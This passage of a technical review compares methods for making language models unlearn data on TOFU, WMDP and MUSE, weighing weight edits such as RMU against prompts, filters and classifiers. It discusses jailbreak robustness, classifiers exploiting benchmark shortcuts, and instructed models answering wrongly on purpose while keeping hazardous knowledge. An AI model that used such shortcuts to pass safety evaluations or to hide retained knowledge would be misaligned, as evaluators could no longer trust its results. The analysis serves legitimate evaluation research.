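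Zero is the wrong target. The retrained model has never encountered the authors, yet it scores 0.41 on questions about them because its wrong guesses share wording with the true answers. A model with no knowledge of the authors would score near zero only if it avoided answering or could no longer write sentences.

On the 5% forget set, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B scores 0.004 on the forget questions and 0.003 on the retain questions, so the low forget score doesn't show selective forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* found the same pattern in its baselines on the two larger sets, and took their very low ROUGE scores as a sign that the answers were mostly nonsense. Its own method came closest to the retrained model's ROUGE on those sets and reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set.

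Papers that drop the retrained model as a reference can't distinguish a plausible wrong guess from a refusal, and will rank the refusal higher. Without that reference, preference optimisation would beat gradient ascent by a wide margin in Deng and colleagues' table (0.175 against 0.482), although gradient ascent is closer to the retrained model on both ROUGE-L and forget quality.

There is still a case for dropping the test against the retrained model. Thaker and colleagues point out that ordinary users never have that model to compare with, so a system can protect the data well and still fail the test. In the *Position* paper, they add that it is unclear whether inventing an answer is better than refusing. The retrained model invents a genre for an author it doesn't know. For a real person, an invented biography could be worse than "I'm not sure". But researchers who aim for refusal should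 include an output filter in their comparison, because a filter achieves it without changing the weights.

Weight edits also do poorly against the reference. Of the eight that Deng and colleagues tested on this model, seven have p-values below 0.05, and FLAT only just passes. Calculated back from the p-values, D is about 0.48 for the filter, 0.38 for gradient ascent and 0.30 for FLAT. With 40 questions, the difference between gradient ascent's clear failure and FLAT's pass is three questions.

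A method can also pass without changing the weights. GUARD, which has the highest forget quality in the table, keeps a copy of the forget set. When a classifier flags a question, GUARD looks up the closest match in that copy, extracts the key phrases of the true answer and stops the model from writing them. A system that stores the forbidden answers in full can therefore pass TOFU's main test of forgetting. A prompt alone passed once, on Falcon3-7B-Instruct, where Deng and colleagues' instruction reached a forget quality of 0.097, higher than GUARD or any of the weight edits.

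GUARD also shows the effect of sample size. Its D is about 0.24 on the 5% set and 0.25 on the 1% set, so it is no further from the retrained model on the larger set. Its forget quality still drops to 0.000018 there, because the test uses five times as many questions, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect.

### Do guardrails fail as the list grows?

Maini and colleagues left prompting out of TOFU because the data stays in the model, so they saw no real privacy in it. Dorna and colleagues set it aside in *OpenUnlearning* because it doesn't scale. A company may receive thousands of deletion requests, and an instruction or filter that has to handle all of them could become slow, unreliable or both.

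Thaker and colleagues' results for plain Llama-2-7B seem to support this. Retain accuracy fell from 0.75 with two names on the list to 0.10 with ten, and they count declining performance on longer lists among the drawbacks of guardrails. But accuracy rose to 0.21 with twenty names, and they couldn't tell whether the length of the list or the particular names were responsible. GPT-4 read the same lists and stayed above 0.99, while the name search stayed at 1.0 and the trained classifier fell slightly, to 0.93. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model makes a bad filter, but it provides much less evidence about filters in general.

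Weight edits also scale poorly. In Deng and colleagues' tables for Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent leaves a model utility of 0.60 after removing 2 authors and zero after removing 10. A version of NPO that also trains on retained data leaves 0.60 after removing 2 authors, 0.30 after 10 and 0.05 after 20. The output filter keeps its full utility throughout, but only because Deng and colleagues assumed perfect detection, so that row is not evidence about scaling. Their real classifier, a small network trained on original and reworded questions, does provide evidence. With 20 authors, it missed 1% of newly reworded forget questions and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the retain questions.

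The most direct test of the objection is in *ICCU*, where Pan and Wang compare three input filters on unlearning requests that arrive one after another. The table gives the share of questions in the 10% set that each filter refused once it had to cover all three of TOFU's forget sets.

| Filter | Forget questions refused | Retain questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-2-7B | 0.180 | 0.018 |
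| Prompted Llama-3-8B | 0.507 | 0.148 |
| Trained classifier (either model) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ICCU with Llama-2-7B | 0.938 | 0.009 |
| ICCU with Llama-3-8B | 0.925 | 0.006 |

Prompted Llama-2-7B again performs badly. It lets through more than four fifths of the forbidden questions, whereas in Thaker and colleagues' experiment it blocked almost everything. Pan and Wang used the chat version and showed it questions instead of replies, and either change may have contributed to the difference. A filter whose results vary this much with such details is unreliable however long the list is.

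The classifier's perfect score is fragile too. Pan and Wang attribute it partly to overfitting, and their results on translated questions support this. The classifier refused 49% of the forget questions when they were translated into French, and only about 11% in Portuguese or Russian. ICCU refused more than 92% in all three languages.

ICCU avoids the long list. It sorts the forget data into clusters of similar questions and has a language model write one refusal rule for each cluster. It then discards the data, keeping only the rules and a numerical summary of each cluster's position. When a new question arrives, ICCU first compares it with those positions. If it isn't close to any of them, the main model answers it as usual. Otherwise, a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether one applies, so the prompt stays short however many rules there are. The initial comparison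 is quick, which saves time on unrelated questions. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, ICCU took 45 milliseconds per question on average, against 139 when every question went to the language model.

To test a longer series of requests, Pan and Wang removed half of TOFU's authors in 20 rounds of five. By the end, ICCU had 400 rules. The refusal rate for any earlier round changed by at most 0.02 as ICCU added later rules, and the system wrongly refused between 2% and 5% of questions about the authors it was supposed to keep. This is good evidence that guardrails need not get worse with every request.

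*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B. It measures how often each method recognised a forget question, both in its ordinary form and under a jailbreak, an input written to get round the model's restrictions.

| Method | 10 authors | 20 authors | 20 authors, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with wrong examples | 77.0% | 77.8% | 31.4% |
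| Plain prompt | 71.0% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| Prompted filter | 94.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Thaker and colleagues' guardrail | 95.5% | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No method does noticeably worse with 20 authors than with 10. The two plain prompting methods are much weaker than the filters, especially under attack, so Dorna and colleagues may have been right to leave out prompting, but for a different reason. Yang and colleagues' own hybrid method trains the model to produce different word scores on forgotten material, then refuses whenever it detects that difference.

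This comparison answers only half of the objection. Plain Llama-2-7B had failed by refusing permitted questions, while Yang and colleagues' detection figures cover forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues give all four guardrails the same retention score as the unmodified model, so wrongful refusals apparently didn't lower the guardrails' scores. ICCU's experiment measures those refusals, but it covers only 100 invented authors, all with distinct names. None of these studies tested a filter on thousands of requests from real people, some of whom share a name with someone who never asked to be forgotten.

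## WMDP: prompts, filters and classifiers on multiple-choice questions

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much a model knows that could help someone misuse biology, cybersecurity or chemistry, and to test methods for removing that knowledge. WMDP can't be filtered with a list of names, as TOFU can, because its forget set covers parts of scientific fields and the questions worth blocking share much of their vocabulary with ordinary coursework.

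### What WMDP asks

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous facts or is closely related to them. The facts themselves were left out because a public test containing them would help attackers. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668.

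Li and colleagues checked whether such questions are a fair substitute. They privately tested two models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The testing software compares the scores the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token and counts the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. The retain questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in the same format. Li and colleagues look most closely at the four MMLU subjects nearest to the forget set: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. They also use MT-Bench, which grades the model's replies in short conversations on a scale up to 10.

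Accuracy near 25% counts as success, although a model that knew only ordinary biology could probably rule out some wrong options and score higher.

For unlearning, WMDP includes one collection of biology papers and one of cybersecurity documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues did not use the test questions in their own method, because they wanted it to generalise from a sample of a field to the rest of it. Some guardrails that later did well on WMDP had no such restriction.

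### What RMU changes

Li and colleagues also proposed RMU, which became the standard weight edit on this benchmark. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and to keep its activations for other text unchanged.

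The training minimises a sum of two losses. The first applies to text from the forget set:

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

M_updated(t) is the list of activations that the model in training produces for token t at one chosen layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout, and c is a large number. The second loss applies to harmless text, for which RMU uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

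L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_frozen(t) is what the original model produces for the same token. The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight given to the harmless text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two activations, and the original model produces (1, 2) for some token. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 20. If the token comes from hazardous text, the target is c·u = (12, 16), and the loss starts at 11² + 14² = 317. Training pushes the activations towards this target, which is about nine times as far from zero as the original activations. If the token comes from Wikitext, the target is (1, 2), so the loss starts at zero and grows only if the activations move away from their original values.

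The target c·u is the same for every hazardous token, so it contains no information about the text. If training reached it exactly, the later layers would receive identical input for every token of a hazardous question, with nothing to indicate the question's subject. In practice, training moves the activations only part of the way to the target, but Li and colleagues found that larger activations already make it hard for later layers to process the text.

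RMU updates the weights of just three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. The other layers keep their original weights, so RMU may not delete the knowledge they hold. Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations to pick the right option. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues conclude that RMU doesn't merely mask the information. But a linear classifier can find only knowledge that the activations represent in a simple form. Li and colleagues also concede that their method doesn't stop someone who has the weights from training the knowledge back in.

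The WMDP paper applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because its authors were unsure that the benefit there would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

### One sentence, then two questions

Thaker and colleagues tried two guardrails on Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues had tested RMU on. For the simpler guardrail, they put one sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly."

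The other was an input filter, since a one-letter reply gives an output filter nothing to check. A second model, Llama-2-7B, checked each question first.

Llama-2-7B first classified whether a question concerned topics such as biology and computer science. If it didn't, Zephyr-7B received the question unchanged. If it did, Llama-2-7B then answered yes or no to whether the text would suit "a general college biology or computer science exam". If the answer was no, Zephyr-7B received the question with an instruction to give a random incorrect answer. Thaker and colleagues added the first step because the exam check alone would have blocked every question about history or law.

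The table compares both guardrails with RMU and with SSD (selective synaptic dampening), an older method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget data. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| | Base model | SSD | RMU | Prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forget (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| Biology | 63.7 | 50.2 | 31.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
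| Chemistry | 45.8 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| **Retain (higher is better)** | | | | | |
| College biology | 68.1 | 46.5 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 5.48 | 7.10 | 6.81 | 6.48 |

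RMU lowers accuracy far more than either guardrail in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields where it was applied. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the fairest measure is the share of accuracy above 25% that each method removes. In biology, RMU removes 84% of it, the filter 42% and the prompt 39%. In cybersecurity, the figures are 83%, 35% and 22%.

Li and colleagues never tried to remove chemistry with RMU, so its chemistry score of 45.8 is identical to the base model's. The filter's lower score of 35.3 therefore isn't a real win over RMU. SSD does slightly better than the filter on chemistry.

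On the retain side, the filter beats RMU on all four neighbouring subjects, including by 22 points in virology and 19 in computer security. RMU reduces virology accuracy almost to chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to using Wikitext as the only harmless text, which gives RMU no way to learn to distinguish dangerous virology from introductory virology. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because text so similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it was unlearning. The *Position* paper raises the possibility that effective unlearning should cause some loss on related retain questions. Checking this would require a model retrained without the hazardous papers, to measure how much virology it still knows.

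The advantage disappears when scores are averaged over all of MMLU. Most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with biology or computing, so RMU's damage is limited to a few subjects and hardly affects the average. The filter does worse than RMU on MT-Bench, so Llama-2-7B must have flagged some ordinary conversations, even though few of them have anything to do with weapons.

In college computer science, the filter oddly raises accuracy from 50% to 54%. Unflagged questions reach the model unchanged and get the same answers as before, so the gain can come only from flagged questions where the instruction to answer incorrectly happened to produce the right letter. MMLU has 100 questions in this subject, so the difference is four questions and means little.

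Thaker and colleagues summarise their results across benchmarks as "comparable to finetuning". On WMDP, that is a fair summary for SSD, because the filter scores within about three points of SSD on all three forget subjects and much better on every retain subject. It isn't fair for RMU, the stronger edit. Thaker and colleagues also say that the one-sentence prompt is useful as a quick check but may not be a realistic way to compete.

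### Where the filter loses

The filter could fail in two ways. Llama-2-7B could fail to flag a dangerous question, or Zephyr-7B could ignore the instruction and answer correctly anyway. The accuracies don't separate the two, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose that Zephyr-7B does no better than chance on flagged questions. If a share f of the biology questions is flagged, accuracy should be

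63.7·(1 − f) + 25·f = 47.5

which gives f = 0.42. If Zephyr-7B obeyed perfectly and got every flagged question wrong, f would be only 0.25. Either way Llama-2-7B would have let most of the biology questions through. The estimate assumes that flagged questions are as hard as the others, and f would be higher if Zephyr-7B often ignored the instruction.

The instruction also makes accuracy a misleading measure of forgetting. A model can reliably give wrong answers only if it can identify the right ones. A model that followed the instruction on every question would score 0%, which a model without the knowledge could not do, and anyone who knew about the instruction could use each answer to rule out an option. Yet if lower accuracy counts as better, 0% looks like more thorough forgetting than 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score far below chance on WMDP should count as evidence that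 the model still has the knowledge.

### A classifier that had to see the test

For their third guardrail, Thaker and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no questions with a trained classifier of the kind they had used on TOFU.

The researchers first trained the classifier on the scraped articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, but it performed at chance on the test questions. They suggest that the articles look too different from multiple-choice questions for the classifier to apply what it had learned.

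So they trained the classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and held out the other half. On the held-out half, accuracy fell to 31.7 in biology, 39.8 in cybersecurity and 34.8 in chemistry. The biology score is close to RMU's 31.2, and virology stayed at 49.4, whereas RMU had cut it to 25.9. In cybersecurity the classifier is no better than the one-sentence prompt and much worse than RMU, which scored 28.2. It also reduced general ability more than RMU did, scoring 54.1 on all of MMLU and 6.45 on MT-Bench.

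The classifier did about as well on the held-out questions as on the full set, so it had learned a general difference between WMDP and MMLU questions rather than memorising individual ones. That difference may be how dangerous the questions are, but it could also be their difficulty, their style or the habits of the people who wrote the two tests.

The comparison with RMU is also uneven, because RMU had no access to the questions. Thaker and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic, since a company could train its classifier on the questions that users actually send, but they advise caution with the result. Their defence seems reasonable for a company protecting a product, but the company would first have to identify the dangerous questions, which the benchmark had already labelled in the experiment.

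### The word "college"

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed ECO, a more ambitious guardrail. It ran into the same difficulty, though its designers did not notice. A trained classifier checks each question, and ECO slightly scrambles any the classifier flags before the main model processes them.

The scrambling happens in the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts the tokens of its input. ECO adds random noise to the first number in each token's list. A single value, σ, sets the strength of the noise. Liu and colleagues tune it by running the model with slightly stronger and slightly weaker noise and moving towards whichever brings the model closer to its target:

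σ_new = σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / (2μ)

Here d is the distance between the model's score and the score a retrained model should get, μ is the small change in strength, and η is the step size. No retrained model exists for WMDP, so the target is the score expected from random guessing. They tuned σ on 100 synthetic questions with Zephyr-7B and used the same value for every other model.

On Zephyr-7B, ECO scored 24.7% in biology, 26.5% in chemistry and 24.4% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score equalled the original model's to one decimal place. ECO leaves the main model's weights unchanged, and it scores about 25% because Liu and colleagues chose noise that would produce that score. Its success therefore depends on the classifier recognising which questions to scramble.

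In the first version of the paper, the classifier used a shortcut to tell WMDP questions from retain questions. The standard testing software introduces every question with a line that begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and then names the subject. According to the *Position* paper, the subjects of the retain questions generally contained the word "college", as in "college biology", while those of the WMDP questions didn't. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing.

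Liu and colleagues had guarded against a related shortcut. Most of their harmless training questions had no subject line, so a classifier could have learned to flag any question that had one. They prevented this by adding 285 harmless questions with subject lines, but the classifier could still use the subjects named in those lines to tell the questions apart.

The later version of the paper accepts the criticism and credits the group that made it. Its diagnosis is slightly broader, that the classifier relied on the subject named in the line and ignored the content of the question. That fits the data better, since retain subjects such as virology don't contain the word "college" either. Liu and colleagues then made three changes:

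- They had a large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, write 3,000 new questions from the texts that WMDP supplies, along with new harmless ones.
- They left the subject line out of the training data.
- They switched to a classifier built on Llama Guard, a small model that Meta designed for screening unsafe text.

Converting the supplied articles into questions also answers one of the objections to Thaker and colleagues' own classifier. Training on the unconverted articles had failed because they don't look like questions, and the conversion avoids this problem without using the test.

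The repaired classifier's accuracy is less clear. The later version reports that a classifier trained on synthetic questions misses about 0.9% of WMDP questions and wrongly flags about 0.7% of harmless ones. But the data table still lists 300 synthetic WMDP questions for training, not 3,000, so these error rates may come from the old classifier.

A separate experiment on MMLU raises a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues asked models to forget one subject, such as law, and keep a closely related one, such as jurisprudence. They trained these classifiers without subject lines too, and the classifiers still missed only 8 of 1,534 questions on professional law and wrongly flagged only 8 of 108 on jurisprudence. This is good evidence that a classifier can separate similar subjects by content. However, scrambling 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions should lower accuracy by roughly 3.6 points, and the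 paper reports an accuracy of 74.1 both with and without ECO. The accuracy figures may therefore predate the classifiers trained without subject lines.

The later version also reports a test in which the classifier was trained on only 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and 2 chemistry questions. It missed about 27% of the forbidden questions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of chemistry examples, but chemistry makes up only about a ninth of WMDP, so the classifier probably missed many questions in the other fields too.

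Thaker and colleagues' two-step filter is open to a milder version of the same objection. They did not train it on WMDP, but they knew that the harmless questions came largely from college exams, and they asked Llama-2-7B whether each question would suit one. They observe that the filter detects the main difference between the two sets, which is expert versus non-expert knowledge. A filter of this kind might well block a harmless research-level question about breeding orchids, and it might let through a dangerous question in simple words.

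A guardrail can therefore score well on WMDP by recognising which questions come from the benchmark. This is easier than recognising dangerous content, because the forbidden and permitted questions come from different sources and any difference between the sources is enough to separate them. Weight edits can also depend on surface cues, as experiments with swapped answer options have shown. But a classifier is more prone to this, since its whole task is to tell the two sets apart and it will use whichever difference is easiest to detect.

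### Prompts on larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested plain prompting, in which they told the models not to answer questions in the forbidden field correctly. The table covers five models, and each cell gives accuracy on WMDP biology, then accuracy on all of MMLU.

| Model | Original | Prompt | RMU | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 / 58.9 | 63.2 / 57.8 | 29.7 / 57.5 | 24.7 / 58.9 |
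| Yi-34B | 76.2 / 72.8 | 43.0 / 61.0 | 31.0 / 71.0 | 25.9 / 72.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 71.6 / 67.7 | 46.4 / 61.9 | 32.0 / 66.1 | 25.0 / 67.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (141B) | 77.3 / 73.9 | 56.4 / 69.8 | not tested | 26.7 / 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | 76.5 / 74.7 | 54.4 / 71.2 | not tested | 23.2 / 74.7 |

The instruction had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B, while Thaker and colleagues' sentence had lowered the same model's biology accuracy from 63.7 to 48.7. The effect of a prompt evidently depends heavily on its wording, so one prompt's failure is weak evidence about prompting in general.

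The larger models followed the instruction better than Zephyr-7B, which agrees with the Harry Potter results. But the effect didn't keep growing with size, since Yi-34B lost more accuracy than either of the two largest models. Yi-34B also lost nearly 12 points on MMLU, so part of its apparent forgetting may have been a general drop in accuracy. RMU clearly beat the prompt on all three models where Liu and colleagues tried both, and it lowered MMLU accuracy less on two of them.

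### Agents and newer baselines

Later guardrails use several calls to a language model instead of one. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. An orchestrator decides whether a question is safe. A responder answers safe questions, a deflector gives an uninformative reply to the others, and an evaluator checks the output. An automatic procedure improves the agents' instructions by testing variations on a few examples. Cai and colleagues report near-perfect unlearning on WMDP using 20 training examples and fewer than 300 model calls.

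Few weight-editing methods could learn a field's boundaries from 20 examples. But accuracy is near 25% because the deflector gives uninformative replies, so the score mainly shows that the orchestrator can recognise WMDP questions. The ECO results suggest testing any such system without the standard header and on questions from a different source.

Papers about weight edits have also begun to include guardrails as baselines. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes two methods that it classes as prompt-based, ICUL, which puts worked examples in the prompt, and ALU, which uses a group of language-model agents. The paper's own method, ADU, is a weight edit that trains the model to attend less to sensitive words earlier in the text.

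| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Qwen3-14B: biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| RMU | 39.6 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 36.2 | 66.5 |
| ICUL | 41.3 | 30.5 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 65.2 |
| ALU | 31.9 | 29.9 | 63.8 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 67.7 |
| ADU | 27.3 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 29.4 | 29.1 | 70.9 |

Here a guardrail, ALU, does beat RMU, with lower accuracy on both forget subjects and higher accuracy on MMLU for both models. Of the seven other methods that Chen and colleagues compared with ADU, only ALTER, a recent weight edit, scored lower than ALU on a forget subject, and only in biology on Llama-3.1-8B. ADU's lead would have looked larger if they had left out the prompt-based methods, as many earlier papers did.

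RMU's result here is somewhat suspect. It lowers the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B by 15 points, whereas Li and colleagues lost between one and two points on each of their three models. RMU's results depend on the layer chosen and on c and α, and settings that suit one model may not suit another. The 2024 and 2026 results therefore don't show whether guardrails have overtaken weight edits or RMU needed better tuning.

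Chen and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to change the model itself still needs to edit its weights, despite ALU's score, because prompt-based methods leave knowledge in the model that extraction attacks may recover. But the multiple-choice scores in their table don't measure this advantage of editing weights.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Multiple-choice accuracy is still the usual score on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to measure forgetting. For both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, it reports lower accuracy than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

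The score depends only on which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. In an invented example, a model is meant to forget astronomy, and a question asks for the largest planet, with Jupiter as option B. Before unlearning, the model gives B a probability of 0.70. Afterward, A has 0.27, B has 0.26, and C and D each have less. The model now chooses A, so the question counts as forgotten. If a user asks for the largest planet without listing options, the same model may still write "Jupiter", because the edit disturbed its choice of letter without removing its knowledge of the fact.

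In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for twelve weight-editing methods on WMDP. They found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success and misses how the models behave when they write their own answers. Adding open-ended questions revealed a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness that the multiple-choice scores had partly hidden.

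Low accuracy can also hide damage to a model's ability to write coherent text. Li and colleagues ran an automatic search for inputs that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500, which they interpreted as a sign of resilience. A model that writes gibberish, one that refuses politely and one that makes a sensible wrong guess can all score 25% on multiple choice, although they would be very different to use.

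Multiple-choice questions can also be a stricter test than open ones, however. The fine-tuned Harry Potter model seemed to retain less knowledge when it completed sentences than when it chose between options. The *Position* paper therefore recommends several question formats for each benchmark, including some that developers don't see in advance.

Changing the question format would affect guardrails at least as much as it would affect weight edits. If the model wrote out its answers, output filters would become usable again because they would have text to check. Input classifiers might do worse. Thaker and colleagues' classifier failed on multiple-choice questions when it was trained only on articles, and a classifier trained only on multiple-choice questions could fail similarly on real user prompts.

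## MUSE: which criteria an output filter passes

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the fourth benchmark, scores unlearning on real news articles and novels. Unlike WMDP, it has models write out their answers, which gives an output filter text to check. It also tests, as TOFU does not, whether the model's token probabilities reveal that it was trained on the forget set. On the news articles, an unchanged model with an output filter passes the criteria based on written answers but fails this test.

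### Two corpora and six criteria

The News corpus in MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) consists of BBC articles collected after August 2023. MUSE divides them at random into a forget set of about 0.8 million tokens, a retain set, and a holdout set that no model trains on. The News model is Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles were published. The Books forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. The Books model is ICLM-7B, whose original training data did not include the novels.

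For each corpus, MUSE fine-tunes one copy of the model on the forget and retain sets together and another, the retrained model, on the retain set alone.

Both corpora should be harder for a crude filter than TOFU. On Books, the permitted questions are also about Harry Potter, so a filter that searched for his name would block many of them. On News, the random split leaves no difference in style or subject between forbidden and permitted articles, so a filter needs a list of the forbidden articles.

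Three of the six criteria represent what the owner of the data wants, and three what the company running the model wants:

- no verbatim memorisation: the model does not reproduce the text
- no knowledge memorisation: it cannot answer questions about the text
- no privacy leakage: nobody can detect that it trained on the text
- utility: it can still answer questions about the retain set
- scalability: it copes with large forget sets
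- sustainability: it copes with requests that arrive one after another

To measure verbatim memorisation, MUSE gives the model the first l tokens of each forget text x and compares its continuation with the real one:

VerbMem = average over x of ROUGE-L( f(first l tokens of x), rest of x )

Here f( ) is what the model writes. Knowledge memorisation uses questions q with reference answers a:

KnowMem = average over (q, a) of ROUGE-L( f(q), a )

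GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts of the corpus, and each answer is a short phrase copied exactly from the excerpt. One question asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". Utility is the KnowMem score measured on the retain set. MUSE multiplies all these scores by 100.

Lee and colleagues say that an unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any metric. For the first two criteria, however, they treat scores below the retrained model's as especially good, so a refusal can pass both.

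MUSE tested scalability by enlarging the News forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and sustainability by sending four unlearning requests of 0.8 million tokens each in sequence. The utility of the weight-edited models tended to fall in both tests.

### PrivLeak

Privacy leakage matters even if the model never reproduces the data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on patient records. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned something about that person's health.

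Their score, PrivLeak, relies on a membership inference test called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the tokens in a passage that the model considers least likely. If the model trained on the passage, even those tokens tend to get fairly high probabilities. The test thus gives each passage a score for how unfamiliar it looks to the model. The AUC is then the chance that a random forget passage looks less familiar than a random holdout passage. It should be about 0.5 if the model saw neither set. PrivLeak compares it with the retrained model's AUC:

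PrivLeak = 100 · (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forget articles have unfamiliarity scores of 2.0 and 3.1, and two holdout articles have scores of 2.6 and 3.4. The forget article is less familiar than the holdout article in only one of the four pairs (3.1 against 2.6), so the AUC is 0.25. The retrained model's AUC on News is 0.47. PrivLeak is therefore 100 · (0.25 − 0.47)/0.47, or about −47, which means the forget articles still look too familiar.

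The original model's AUC on News is close to zero, so almost every article it trained on looks more familiar to it than almost every article it didn't. That gives a PrivLeak of −99.8. An AUC of 1 would give about +113, which is also a leak, because articles that look abnormally unfamiliar are just as easy to identify. MUSE accepts scores between −5 and 5.

### Guardrails on the News corpus

Deng and colleagues also tested GUARD on MUSE-News, again taking the forbidden words from a stored copy of the forget set. As the model generates text, GUARD compares several candidate continuations and discards any that contain a forbidden word or a word with a similar meaning.

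The table gives the reported results for GUARD, three other guardrails and some of the weight edits. A method passes on each of the two forget scores if its score is no higher than the retrained model's.

| Method | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
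| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| NPO with training on retained data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| Prompt | 15.4 | 47.9 | 55.2 | −99.6 |
| Prompt with wrong examples | 10.7 | 19.7 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Output filter | 1.1 | 0.3 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| GUARD | 4.3 | 4.9 | 55.2 | 109.6 |

The output filter passes both forgetting criteria by a wide margin and loses no utility. The plain prompt passes on verbatim text but fails on knowledge, where it removes only about half of the difference between the original model and the retrained one (16 of 30.8 points).

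Gradient ascent and NPO have perfect forgetting scores, but neither model can answer any retained question. Lee and colleagues got the same zeros, which may be partly due to their stopping rule. They checked utility after each pass through the data and stopped training once it fell below the retrained model's. Both methods had already destroyed the model's utility by the first check, so stopping earlier might have preserved some of it. Adding training on retained data keeps NPO's utility at 40.5, but the model then fails the knowledge criterion by more than the prompt does.

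If the scores measured distance from the retrained model, the filter would rank below the unmodified model, as it did with OPT-2.7B on Harry Potter. The retrained model's knowledge score is 32.8 points above the filter's and 30.8 points below the unmodified model's. The plain prompt fails the criterion, but its score is within 15 points of the retrained model's.

Deng and colleagues implemented only the prompt and GUARD themselves, and took the other results from earlier work or reproduced them. Because they had a competing method to promote, they had little reason to look for the best possible prompt, and a better one might have passed. Their test favored the filter, however, because they again assumed perfect detection.

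The real classifiers that GUARD uses to flag prompts came close to that standard. The classifier for News questions made no errors on the benchmark's own questions, but it had been trained on them. It missed 1% of reworded forget questions and about 4% of forget questions padded with irrelevant text. The classifier for article openings also made no errors, but its examples of harmless text came from a different collection, CC News, so it may have learned to distinguish BBC articles from other news rather than forbidden BBC articles from permitted ones.

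### Why PrivLeak catches the filter

PrivLeak depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a BBC article. An output filter doesn't change these probabilities, so the filtered model has the same score as the original, −99.8. A prompt changes them slightly, because the instruction comes before the article in the model's input, but the score only moves to −99.6.

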